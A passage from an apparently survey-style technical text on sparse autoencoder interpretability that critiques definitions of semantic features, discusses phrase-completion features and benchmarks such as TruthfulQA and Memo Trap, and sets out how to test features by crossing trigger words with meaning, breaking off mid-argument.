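Some researchers would classify a detector for "No" as a semantic feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* bases its definition on weights, so it requires no example texts. To find the tokens that a feature promotes, it multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. A second version multiplies the encoder direction by the token embeddings to find the tokens that the feature recognises. The feature counts as semantic if its top tokens pass three tests:

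- The top 10 tokens have similar spelling.
- The embeddings of those 10 tokens are close together.
- The scores of the top 100 tokens are concentrated on a few of them.

The spelling test uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one word into another. The similarity of two tokens is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer token. Turning "true" into "untrue" takes two insertions, so their similarity is $1 - 2/6 = 0.67$. Turning "true" into "correct" takes five changes, which gives $1 - 5/7 = 0.29$. The test therefore rates "true" as more similar to its opposite than to a near-synonym. A feature that promotes "No", "no" and "NO" can easily pass all three tests. The spelling comparison is case-sensitive, but the feature does very well on the other two.

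The definition covers a wide range of features. One feature that passed in layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold", which share a meaning but little of their spelling. Another promotes "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". A third promotes "your" in several languages, and a fourth promotes fragments such as "ex", "exh" and "exc", which have no common meaning.

On average, 24% of the features per layer passed in Gemma-2-2B, 26% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama-3.1-8B, judged by the tokens they promote. These figures depend on the cut-offs, which the paper set at the median of each measure in a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Looser cut-offs, at the 25th percentile for strictness, raise the figure for Gemma-2-2B to 50%, and stricter ones, at the 75th, lower it to 10%. The pattern across layers depends less on them. In Gemma, features pass most often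 in the early and late layers. In Llama, the share that pass by the tokens they promote rises from near zero to over 50% in the last layer, while the share that pass by the tokens they recognise starts high and soon becomes negligible.

As a check, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was given the top five tokens of each sampled feature and judged whether they expressed one coherent meaning. It agreed with the classification about 90% of the time or more (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83). This only tests whether the tokens belong together. Three spellings of "no" have one coherent meaning, but the model was given no texts that could show whether the feature also responds to denial in other words.

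The paper also ablated up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, it used the text where the feature was most active, cut off at the point of peak activation. Ablating the feature changed the logit of the token it promotes most by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Ablating a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length changed the same logit by a median of 0.02 to 0.13. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88–100% of the pairs.

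These effects are hundreds of times larger than the medians that Cho and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B. The two studies chose their features differently. The weight-based study also measured each feature's effect at its peak activation, on the token it promotes most, while Cho and colleagues averaged the effect over every position where the feature was active, on the token it detects. The weight-based comparison is also easier to pass than it looks, because the controls had no particular connection to the token whose logit was measured. It confirms that features whose weights promote a word also promote it in practice, at least when they are very active.

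This definition is unsuitable for claims about truth. It includes detectors for the word "No", and it would probably exclude a feature that detects corrections in every wording but influences the answer through attention rather than by promoting a set of similar words. The paper itself calls the features that pass "token-coherent", which better describes what its tests establish.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) count a feature as high-level only if it meets two conditions. At least six of ten texts that strongly activate it, all from different documents, must share a meaning or function, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation mark, may be enough to explain the activations. A feature that detects the word "No" should fail this test. The test uses only texts where the feature is active, so passing it would not by itself show that the feature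 stays inactive when the usual words occur without the meaning.

### Dictionaries with fewer word detectors

One way to reduce the number of word detectors is to give the SAE another way to reconstruct words. Dooms and Wilhelm's tokenized SAE adds a learned vector $w_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\,d_i + w_t.$$

The lookup vector $w_t$ starts as the activation that the token produces directly after BOS. Suppose this is (2.8, 0.1) for "myth", and in some sentence the activation on "myth" is (3.0, 0.5). At this starting value, the features have to reconstruct only the difference, (0.2, 0.4), which comes from the context. Training then adjusts $w_t$ and the features together.

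In layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. Dooms and Wilhelm also rated the complexity of 20 features from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE each feature came from. Their scale ran from 1, for features that respond to single tokens, to 5, for deep semantics. The average was 1.1 for ordinary SAEs and 2.9 for tokenized ones with one type of SAE, and 1.7 and 3.0 with another. They call these scores preliminary because the samples are small. The existing RES-JB SAE, which isn't tokenized, scored 2.5, so other details of training evidently matter too.

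The encoder of a tokenized SAE still receives the whole activation, including the part that identifies the word. A feature can therefore still fire on a single word, although the SAE gains less from learning such a feature. In one reported count, fewer than 5% of features fired strongly on any single token in every tokenized SAE tested. Experimenters should still examine each candidate feature.

Averaging the activations over many tokens removes more of the detail about individual words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation, meaning one message from the user or one reply from the model:

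$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t.$$

Averaging over a turn mostly cancels out details that vary from token to token and keeps a topic or tone that persists. The experiments used Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and about 1.6 million turns from a public collection of chats. A language model judged which of two lists of feature labels described a turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged features over the strongest per-token features in 79.7% of cases, though a short summary in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports 77%. Per-token features were better for identifying the right turn among ten candidates (95.0% correct, against 73.9% for turn-averaged features) because their labels often name particular words in the text.

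Part of the difference in completeness may come from the labelling. The language model that wrote the labels received whole turns for the turn-averaged features, but for the per-token features it received text with individual tokens marked. This would encourage broader descriptions of the turn-averaged features even if both kinds of feature were equally specific.

One of the paper's examples seems close to a truth feature. The model was asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and it answered 95. A turn-averaged feature labelled as incorrect answers to digit-exclusion puzzles was active, while the per-token features related only to digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues chose their examples by hand to illustrate the contrast between turn-averaged and per-token features, and they don't report whether the feature also fires when the model correctly answers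 88. If chat models usually get such puzzles wrong, a feature that detects this type of puzzle would receive the same label.

Turn-averaged SAEs are also less suited to short answers, where each word makes up more of the average. The turns in the training data had about 170 tokens on average, so a single word made up 0.6% of the mean. In an answer of ten tokens it makes up 10%, and the average may still reveal that the answer contains "no". An experimenter also can't apply the SAE token by token to find where a feature is active, because its squared error on single-token activations was 1.8 times the size of the signal, which is worse than returning zero every time. Der and colleagues also trained a nested version that handles both, with errors of 12% on averages and 17% on single tokens. It recovered the concept of a wrong answer in the puzzle example.

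Wang and colleagues tested averaging activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens of ordinary text. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation of a chunk, and their Cross-Chunk SAE uses one chunk to predict the average of the next or previous chunk in the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so attention cannot carry information between them. In a random sample of Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% were high-level under the paper's stricter definition, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK SAE trained on single tokens.

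Wang and colleagues also tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a passage abandons one plan for another. Such passages often contain "wait", but so do sentences with no change of plan, such as "Please wait by the entrance". They chose a feature for each type of reasoning, fixed the activation level that would count as a detection, and then removed the cue words from new passages while keeping the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of these passages, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5%. On the original passages, which included the cue words, one of the token-level SAEs had the best overall detection rate for reasoning, so testing only those passages would have favoured an SAE that depended more on the cue words.

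Mean-Chunk features seem more promising for truthfulness experiments than Cross-Chunk ones. The Cross-Chunk SAE learns to predict a neighbouring passage, which favours features for whatever the two passages share, often their topic. Consistent with this, it was the best at matching passages from the same document that had few words in common (77.0% within the top five results, against 64.1% for the best token-level SAE). But a true sentence can be next to a false one on the same topic, so knowing whether a sentence is true may help little in predicting the neighbouring passage. Mean-Chunk features also have limits, since about two thirds of those sampled failed the test for high-level meaning.

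## Features that complete a memorised phrase

Phrase-completion features fire at or just before the end of a familiar sequence, such as "absence makes the heart grow fonder". They depend on a particular string of words, but they can look more semantic than single-word detectors because they are sensitive to context.

### How a model recalls the last word

In an early study of this kind of recall, *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used the now very old models GPT-2 and BERT. They looked for phrases whose last word a model could hardly get right except from memory. The last word had to be the only correct continuation in any ordinary context, and it had to follow from the whole beginning of the phrase, not just part of it. "Crying over spilt milk" qualifies, because someone who didn't know the idiom could guess any liquid. "It's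 raining cats and dogs" fails the second condition, because "cats" alone suggests "dogs".

The IdioMem dataset contains 814 idioms. It excludes idioms of fewer than four words, those that other models could complete from a fragment, and those whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. GPT-2 medium completed 364 of the 814 (45%), and these counted as memorised.

To follow the recall through the network, Haviv and colleagues multiplied the vector at the final position by the output matrix after every layer, not just the last. This gives a provisional ranking of next tokens at each stage. For memorised idioms in GPT-2 medium, the correct word started at about rank 6,000 and rose to the top while its probability was still near zero. The later layers then raised its probability sharply, to over 0.6. For ordinary text and idioms the model had not memorised, the model's predicted word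 ended with a probability of about 0.2, and the two phases, first the rise in rank and then the rise in probability, were much less distinct.

An intervention supported this account. Each multi-layer perceptron adds thousands of small vectors to the residual stream, and Haviv and colleagues removed either the ten largest or all the others, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time. When the edited layers included the first, removing all but the ten largest changed the prediction for all 100 memorised idioms. The effect of this edit fell steeply over the first ten layers, and in the upper layers it rarely changed the prediction. The experiment tested only memorised idioms, so some of the early damage may affect any prediction, not just recall.

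The same two phases appeared when GPT-2 medium correctly completed factual statements, such as one naming a person's native language. A researcher therefore can't use these phases to tell whether a model is recalling a fact or a memorised phrase.

### Recall spread over many tokens

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found no single internal state at the start of a memorised text that stored the rest of it. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued the training twice, once on the ordinary data and once with new 256-token passages inserted repeatedly. The models in each pair differed in little except whether they had been trained on the passages.

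Huang and colleagues then prompted the second model with the opening of a passage and replaced its internal state, at one token and layer at a time, with one from an unrelated text. The predicted next token should change if it depended on that state. Many later tokens did not depend on any single state in the opening. Some depended on nearby grammar instead, as a closing bracket depends on the bracket it closes. When tokens did depend on the opening, they often did so through the middle layers, which suggests that the model was using more than the identity of individual words. The model that had never seen the passages also predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens correctly. Huang and colleagues conclude that a model reconstructs a memorised text partly through its general ability to predict language.

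These were long passages, which the paper distinguishes from fixed expressions. An idiom's last word is a single token, so the model has less to reconstruct. But the result makes it less likely that one feature is responsible for a phrase. If "absence", "heart" and "grow" each contribute to "fonder", ablating one phrase feature may have little effect because the other contributions remain.

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in the later paper *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the circuits that start and continue a memorised text. A circuit is the smallest part of a network that can perform a given function. They found that circuits that can start a memorised text can also continue it, but some can only continue it.

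When an experimenter scores supplied answers by log probability, a feature that only continues memorised phrases can change the score, even if the model would never have begun the phrase when writing freely. For example, if the supplied answer contains "seven years of bad luck", the model only has to continue "seven years of bad" with "luck".

A model may also process the meaning of a phrase it has memorised. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) traced how Gemma 2 2B handles idioms and found attention between their tokens in layers 0 to 2, followed by what the paper calls semantic integration in layers 3 to 5. Some attention heads were active across many idioms. In *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), models understood idioms better when they had memorised them, though the advantage was smaller for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. A feature that fires on an idiom could therefore be responding to its wording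 or its meaning, and the only way to tell is to test the feature on other sentences.

### How a phrase can pass for a truth

Of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, 18 are in the Proverbs category and 16 are in Misquotations, together about 4%. Stock phrases also appear in answers to other questions. In examples from Lin and colleagues, GPT-J's answer to a question in the Language category is that SOS originally stood for "Save Our Ship", and one of GPT-3's answers is that all artificial intelligences follow the Three Laws of Robotics. Both answers are false and end in a familiar phrase.

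Whether the familiar ending counts as true depends on the question. Here are two constructed ones:

- "How does the proverb that begins 'Absence makes the heart grow' end?" The true answer ends in "fonder" and the false one in "wiser".
- "How does a long separation affect a couple?" The false answer is "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", and the true one is that it varies from couple to couple.

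Suppose ablating a phrase-completion feature lowers the log probability of "fonder" by 0.87 on both questions. If nothing else changes, the truthfulness margin falls by that amount on the first question and rises by it on the second. The feature therefore appears to promote truth on the first question and falsehood on the second.

A feature that completes only one phrase can hardly affect the average over a whole benchmark. If it changes the margin by 0.87 on one question out of 790, the average changes by 0.001. The effect is larger in a small test. If three of 20 hand-picked prompts use the phrase, the same change on each shifts the average by 0.13. A feature that helps the model recall many phrases could have a larger effect on the full benchmark. The attention heads in *Anatomy of an Idiom* suggest that a model uses some of the same components for different idioms, but these heads are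 not SAE features, and the paper studied how the model processes idioms, not how it completes them.

Lin and colleagues tested whether truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA depend on how the questions are worded. Paraphrasing the questions changed the scores little. When they edited one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones. These results are good evidence that the false answers don't mostly come from odd phrasing in the questions. They are weaker evidence against phrase completion, because a model can answer a reworded question with the same memorised phrase. Testing for phrase completion requires rewording the answers.

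No published study appears to report a phrase-completion feature with a measured effect on a truthfulness test. The closest evidence from SAEs is Dooms and Wilhelm's finding that many GPT-2 features respond to common short strings of tokens. The argument for this shortcut relies on what is known about recall and on constructed examples like the two above, so it has less support than the arguments for BOS features and single-word detectors.

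### Memo Trap

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One of the eleven winning tasks, Memo Trap, tests whether a model follows an instruction that conflicts with a memorised phrase. For example, the prompt asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow". The model gets the item right if it assigns "heavy" a higher probability than "fonder". The task has 936 items, and human checkers agreed with all the labels in the sample they saw.

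McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that accuracy fell steadily in most model families as training compute increased. The exceptions were OPT and PaLM, whose accuracy rose slightly at the largest sizes, but even these families started above chance and ended below it. GPT-4 was also below chance and did worse than every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the decline to larger models relying more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. They also note that a model might choose the memorised word as the start of a longer continuation that ends with the required one. A full stop after each option would rule this out.

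The trend does not necessarily continue in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of the eleven prize tasks fell and then recovered as models grew, and that a single worked example in the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped on all of them.

There do not seem to be published Memo Trap scores for current models. The most similar recent test, *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (Mensa, Zane and colleagues, 2026), is in Italian and uses models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. It gave 13 models the beginnings of 100 proverbs, each with four invented endings and the option "None of the other answers", which was always correct.

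| Model | Completes the proverb | Picks the true ending when offered | Rejects four false endings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 91% | 98% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 96% | 99% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 93% | 94% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88% | 75% | 6% |

When o3 was wrong in Mensa and colleagues' test, it chose a literal synonym of the true ending 87% of the time, although the prompt asked for the exact proverb. This doesn't fit well with their conclusion that models rely heavily on memorised patterns instead of understanding, because matching only the memorised string wouldn't particularly favour the synonym. The errors look more like a preference for the nearest meaning, or a bias against answering "none". Unlike Memo Trap, the test also never offers the familiar ending as the wrong answer.

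Newer models have still memorised plenty of text. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of well-known riddles and measured how closely they reproduced the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.35 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.70. Models that recited more riddles almost word for word also solved more of them (a rank correlation of 0.88). The paper takes this as a sign that they retrieve the answers from memory, though stronger models might be better at both reciting and solving.

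Memo Trap is useful for studying features mainly because neither ending is true or false, so ablating a truth feature should change little. Suppose the model gives the required word, "heavy", a logit of 11.0 and the memorised word, "fonder", 12.5. If ablating a phrase-completion feature lowers the logit of "fonder" by 2.0, "heavy" goes from trailing by 1.5 to leading by 0.5. Ablating a feature that helps the model follow instructions should instead widen the original gap.

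The experimenter should also run the same opening without the instruction. Ablating the phrase feature should again make "fonder" less likely. A feature for the single word "fonder" can produce the same results if it is active at that point and makes the word more likely, so the experimenter cannot use Memo Trap to tell the two kinds of shortcut apart.

### Four variants of one quotation

Four sentences are enough to distinguish the simplest cases. The activations below are invented. Each is the feature's maximum over the sentence, excluding the BOS token. The semantic feature responds to the idea that separation strengthens affection.

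| Sentence | Phrase feature, fires on the last word | Phrase feature, fires just before it | "fonder" detector | Semantic feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Absence makes the heart grow fonder. | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Absence makes the heart grow heavy. | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| People love each other more after time apart. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| My uncle is fonder of his garden than of his car. | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

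The single-word detector fires on both sentences that contain its word. The semantic feature fires on the original and the paraphrase. Both kinds of phrase feature fire on the original but not on either of the last two sentences.

Replacing the last word has no effect on a feature that fires just before it, because the text up to "grow" is identical in the first two sentences. The experimenter should record where in the sentence the feature fires, as well as its maximum activation. A semantic feature can fire at "grow" if the model has already predicted the rest of the proverb, so a nonzero value in the second row doesn't rule out a semantic feature. The paraphrase is a better test for a feature that fires this early.

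The paraphrase has to change nearly all the words. Huang and colleagues tested methods for making GPT-Neo 125M forget memorised passages. They checked recall with the original prompts and with versions that shifted the starting point or swapped one word for a similar one. After one of these methods, the model reproduced an average of 19 tokens when given the original prompts, 35 when given the shifted ones and 31 when given those with a swapped word. The last two figures are inflated, because they take the best result from a large set of altered prompts for each passage. Even so, small changes of wording don't always stop recall, so a feature that fires on "absence makes the heart become fonder" may still be a phrase feature.

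The model must be able to complete the chosen phrase. GPT-2 medium failed to do so for more than half of the idioms in IdioMem. The model should also be unable to produce the last word from only a fragment of the phrase. If "the heart grow" is enough for it to produce "fonder", the feature may be detecting a sequence of two or three words, and the experimenter should test that fragment in a separate sentence.

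A test on one quotation can also give a misleading result, since a feature might fire on the paraphrase because of the word "love". The experimenter should repeat the test with several paraphrases and a few dozen phrases, including some whose familiar ending is the true answer and some whose familiar ending is false. The experimenter should then check whether each phrase feature fires on one phrase or many, because only a feature that fires on many is likely to have much effect on a large benchmark.

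## Testing a feature by changing the text

The four sentences about absence and the heart are a small example of a general test. The test varies whether the trigger word is present independently of whether the meaning is present, so the two no longer always occur together.

### Crossing the word with the meaning

Suppose a feature has the automatic label "debunking" and fires most strongly on "myth". The experimenter writes many texts of each of four kinds:

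| | Corrects a false belief | Corrects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| With "myth" | It is a myth that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. | In Greek class we read a myth about Orpheus. |
| Without "myth" | Cracking your knuckles has never given anyone arthritis, whatever people say. | My brother cracks his knuckles before he plays the piano. |

For each kind, the experimenter records the firing rate. This is the share of texts in which the feature's highest activation after the BOS token exceeds a threshold fixed beforehand. Say the rates are 0.96 with both the word and the meaning, 0.91 with the word only, 0.07 with the meaning only and 0.02 with neither. The word effect is the average difference that the word makes, and the meaning effect is the average difference that the meaning makes:

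$$E_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.96-0.07)+(0.91-0.02)\bigr] = 0.89,$$

$$E_{\text{meaning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.96-0.91)+(0.07-0.02)\bigr] = 0.05.$$

The feature detects the word "myth". A researcher who compared debunkings that contain the word with unrelated text would have seen only the first and last rates, and their difference of 0.94 would have seemed to confirm the label.

The two averages leave out the interaction, which is the effect of meaning when the word is present minus its effect when the word is absent. For the "myth" detector, this is (0.96 − 0.91) − (0.07 − 0.02) = 0. The other features below are also invented.

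| Feature | Both | Word only | Meaning only | Neither | Word effect | Meaning effect | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "myth" detector | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Semantic feature | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| Sense detector | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Mixed feature | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.46 | −0.80 |

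The sense detector and the mixed feature have identical word and meaning effects, but they fire on different texts. The sense detector fires only when "myth" means a false belief, so it misses corrections worded any other way. The mixed feature fires on corrections in any wording, but also when "myth" refers to a traditional story, such as that of Orpheus. Experimenters should therefore report the firing rate for each of the four combinations of word and meaning.

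### Building the texts

1. Write the meaning down in one sentence and list the trigger words, using the tokens with the highest mean activation in data set aside for this. Keep the excerpts that suggested the label out of the test.

2. Express the meaning without the trigger words. Start with synonyms ("misconception", "old wives' tale"), then write sentences that contain no such noun ("No study has ever found this"). A feature that fires on the synonyms but not on the sentences may be detecting a short list of words.

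3. Translate the texts, after checking that the model understands the language. German "Mythos" and French "mythe" look too much like "myth" to be useful. A feature can also detect one word in several languages, so the translations should include sentences without any equivalent of the trigger word.

4. Use the trigger word in another sense, such as the myth of Orpheus, or "No. 7 bus" for a feature that fires on "no".

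5. Add negated and truth-flipped minimal pairs, which differ in as few words as possible. Adding "doesn't" turns "smoking causes cancer" into a falsehood, but turns the claim about knuckles and arthritis into a truth. A negation feature should fire on both sentences with "doesn't", and a truth feature on the true sentence of each pair.

6. Put each sentence at the start of the input, after 20 tokens of neutral text and after 200. The rates should stay about the same.

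7. Ask two people who have not seen the activations to sort the texts into the four kinds, and drop the texts on which they disagree. Then check whether length or negation alone can separate the corrections from the rest.

In "the myth of Orpheus", the model processes "myth" before "Orpheus", so a feature for corrections might reasonably fire a little on "myth". Sentences that test another sense of a trigger word should therefore establish that sense before the word appears, as "In Greek class" does in the table. A feature also can't respond to a correction until the sentence has become a correction, so a test that reads a single early token will miss the response.

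### How many texts

With 100 texts of each kind, the 95% confidence intervals for the "myth" detector's four rates are 0.90–0.98, 0.84–0.95, 0.03–0.14 and 0.01–0.07. (These use Wilson's formula, which works better near 0 and 1 than adding and subtracting two standard errors.) For $n$ independent texts of each kind, the standard error of the word effect, and also of the meaning effect, is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\sum_c \frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.205}{100}} \approx 0.023,$$

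where $p_c$ is the rate for each kind of text. The word effect is then 0.85–0.93 and the meaning effect 0.01–0.09. With 25 texts of each kind and the same rates, the intervals would be 0.80–0.98 and −0.04–0.14. That is already enough to identify a word detector. The larger sample mainly helps to decide whether the meaning has any effect at all.

Estimating rates near 0.5 takes more texts. In the worst case, 100 texts of each kind give a margin of about ±0.10 for the two effects, and reaching ±0.05 takes about 384 of each. The margin for the interaction is always twice as wide. Showing that a feature doesn't fire also takes a fair number of texts. If it fires on none of 20, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, and if it fires on none of 100, the rate could be as high as 3%.

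These figures assume that the texts are independent. If the 100 texts are five variants on each of 20 topics, and variants on one topic have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 33 independent texts. The interval for the meaning effect would then widen to between −0.03 and 0.13. The experimenter can account for this by resampling whole topics with replacement a few thousand times and recomputing the effects each time.

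It is also a mistake to keep adding texts until an interval excludes zero, since this will eventually show an effect where none exists. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, describes a method for ablation tests that avoids this problem and would also suit firing tests. Each feature gets a running score, called an e-value. If there is no effect, the score's expected value is at most 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the experimenter checks. A correction across features limits the share of false discoveries even if the features' results depend on each other.

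### Injecting trigger tokens into ordinary text

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) is the latest version of Ma, Liang and colleagues' study of candidate "reasoning" features. The researchers took 1,000 texts each from a collection of written-out reasoning on mathematics, another on general questions, and a general collection of web text. They cut the texts to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average activations on reasoning and web text divided by their pooled standard deviation. For each model, layer and reasoning collection, they kept the top 100 features that also passed two statistical screens. The average $d$ of these features was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

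Reasoning and web text also differ in other ways, such as topic, tone and the use of "I", which favours features for style from the start. The two reasoning collections also produced quite different candidates. In the Gemma 3 models, they shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features.

For each candidate feature, the researchers listed the tokens on which it was most active on average and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting three tokens at the front, scattering them, replacing random words, or inserting two-word and three-word sequences. They compared activations on 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, again using Cohen's $d$, and classified each feature by its largest effect across the eight methods. They called a feature "token-driven" if that effect was at least 0.8, and at least weakly token-driven if it was 0.2 or more. They called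 the remaining features "context-dependent".

| Model | Large effect (0.8 or more) | Any effect (0.2 or more) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 23–54% | 45–83% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 39–66% | 72–90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46% | 59–77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26–37% | 67–83% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6–8% | 43–46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1–2% | 43–56% |

The paper's headline range of 45–90% covers the first three models. In the paper's first version, it was 59–94%. The latest version's full range, which includes the other three models and two alternative ways of ranking the features, is 43–96%. Across the first three models, 74% of the candidates showed some effect and 44% showed a large effect. The Gemma 2 models have almost no features with large effects, so how far single tokens account for a candidate depends heavily on the model and SAE.

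Choosing the best of eight methods could inflate the results, but probably not by much. With 500 texts in each group, a $d$ of 0.2 is about three standard errors from zero, so chance would rarely produce it even in eight attempts. A more serious problem is that 0.2 is a small effect to count against a feature.

In one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with the mathematics collection, putting the tokens at the front had the largest effect for about 70% of the features. The paper interprets this to mean that the presence of the tokens is usually enough. But their position may also matter, because tokens at the front can influence every later position through attention, and expressions such as "First, I need to" usually open a sentence. The baseline was unaltered text. Inserting three unrelated tokens at the same places would show how much of the effect comes from those particular tokens.

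### The search for counterexamples

The researchers then examined up to 20 context-dependent features from each configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts with the activation at each token. Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might detect and wrote two kinds of test text:

- text without reasoning that follows the pattern, which counts as a false positive if the activation exceeds half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning texts
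- paraphrases of reasoning texts, which count as false negatives if the activation stays below 5% of that maximum

Each round produced five texts of each kind. The search stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if it had found three valid counterexamples of each kind. Gemini then classified the feature. It classified all 248 features in the main experiments as confounds, 236 of them with high confidence. It also classified the 126 features from the extra models and rankings as confounds.

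For example, one Gemma-3-4B feature fired on passages that split a calculation into steps. Gemini concluded that the feature responds to words like "separately" and "individually" in a list of steps, and made it fire with instructions for wrapping china and ironing shirts. The feature did not fire on a paraphrase about counting the minutes from half past ten to noon.

Finding a few counterexamples doesn't show how often a feature fails, since even a good feature makes some mistakes. The semantic feature in the table above fires on 5% of texts with only the word and misses 9% of texts with only the meaning. If each attempt were a random draw at those rates, a search would find three false positives and three false negatives within ten rounds about 39% of the time, and within two rounds less than 0.1% of the time. According to the paper's figures for 153 features, 75% of the searches finished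 within two rounds. The searches were guided rather than random, but finishing so quickly suggests that counterexamples were common.

The published counterexamples are less convincing as examples of text with and without reasoning. In one false positive, the writer explains how they will structure a review of a novel, and planning a review is arguably reasoning. One supposed paraphrase of a reasoning passage states that machine learning helps healthcare and lists applications. It omits the original passage's deliberation, so a true reasoning feature should not activate on it either. Labels from people who hadn't seen the activations would have helped.

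The study also includes a small steering experiment on the top three features in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. The researchers added each feature's decoder direction at twice the feature's maximum activation and tested the model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---:|---:|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
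| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. The second figure is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. The experiment had no control features, and such strong steering can damage a model in many ways. The paper warns that steering is not a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

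### When wording and meaning go together

The paper gives a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to favour features for wording. It models an activation as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is a single fixed direction for a verbal cue, and $g$ is random variation within the reasoning, spread evenly over many other directions. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best sparse code shrinks each component by $\lambda/2$ and sets anything smaller to zero. Take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. The other components have a typical size of only 0.1, so most of them vanish, and just 1.2% of their combined squared length remains.

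This result assumes that only the cue has a stable direction. If reasoning also had one, the SAE could keep it just as efficiently. The derivation therefore explains how an SAE could keep a cue instead of reasoning, but it does not establish whether a given meaning, such as truth, lacks a stable direction.

The researchers note that reasoning has to use language, so patterns of words can be a genuine part of how a model expresses it. They don't rule out features that respond to both wording and reasoning, or reasoning that is spread over many features.

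Their design only partly deals with this. Token injection compares texts that have only the word with texts that have neither the word nor the meaning. The difference is 0.91 − 0.02 = 0.89 for the "myth" detector in the earlier table and 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87 for the mixed feature. These results are nearly the same, although the mixed feature fires on 89% of corrections without the word and the "myth" detector on only 7%. Paraphrases would distinguish the two features, but the researchers used them only to test a sample of the features that token injection had failed to activate. They did not test 1,152 of the 1,400 main candidates (82%) this way.

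The study is therefore good evidence that responding differently to reasoning and ordinary text is not enough to call a feature a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence that none of the candidates responded to reasoning. Researchers who repeat the study for truthfulness should remove the cue words from corrections for every candidate, as Wang and colleagues did with passages about changing plans, and measure all four rates.

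### Rejecting a semantic feature by mistake

A feature may respond weakly to a word and still be semantic. In ordinary text, the word "myth" makes a correction more likely, and a model could represent that before the meaning of the sentence is clear. Rejecting every feature that a word activates would therefore remove some semantic features.

Suppose a feature's average activation is 0.5 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2, and rises to 1.0 when someone inserts "myth". Cohen's $d$ is 0.25, so the study's rules would classify the feature as weakly token-driven. But if the feature averages 8.0 on corrections without the word, the word has only a small part of the effect that the meaning has:

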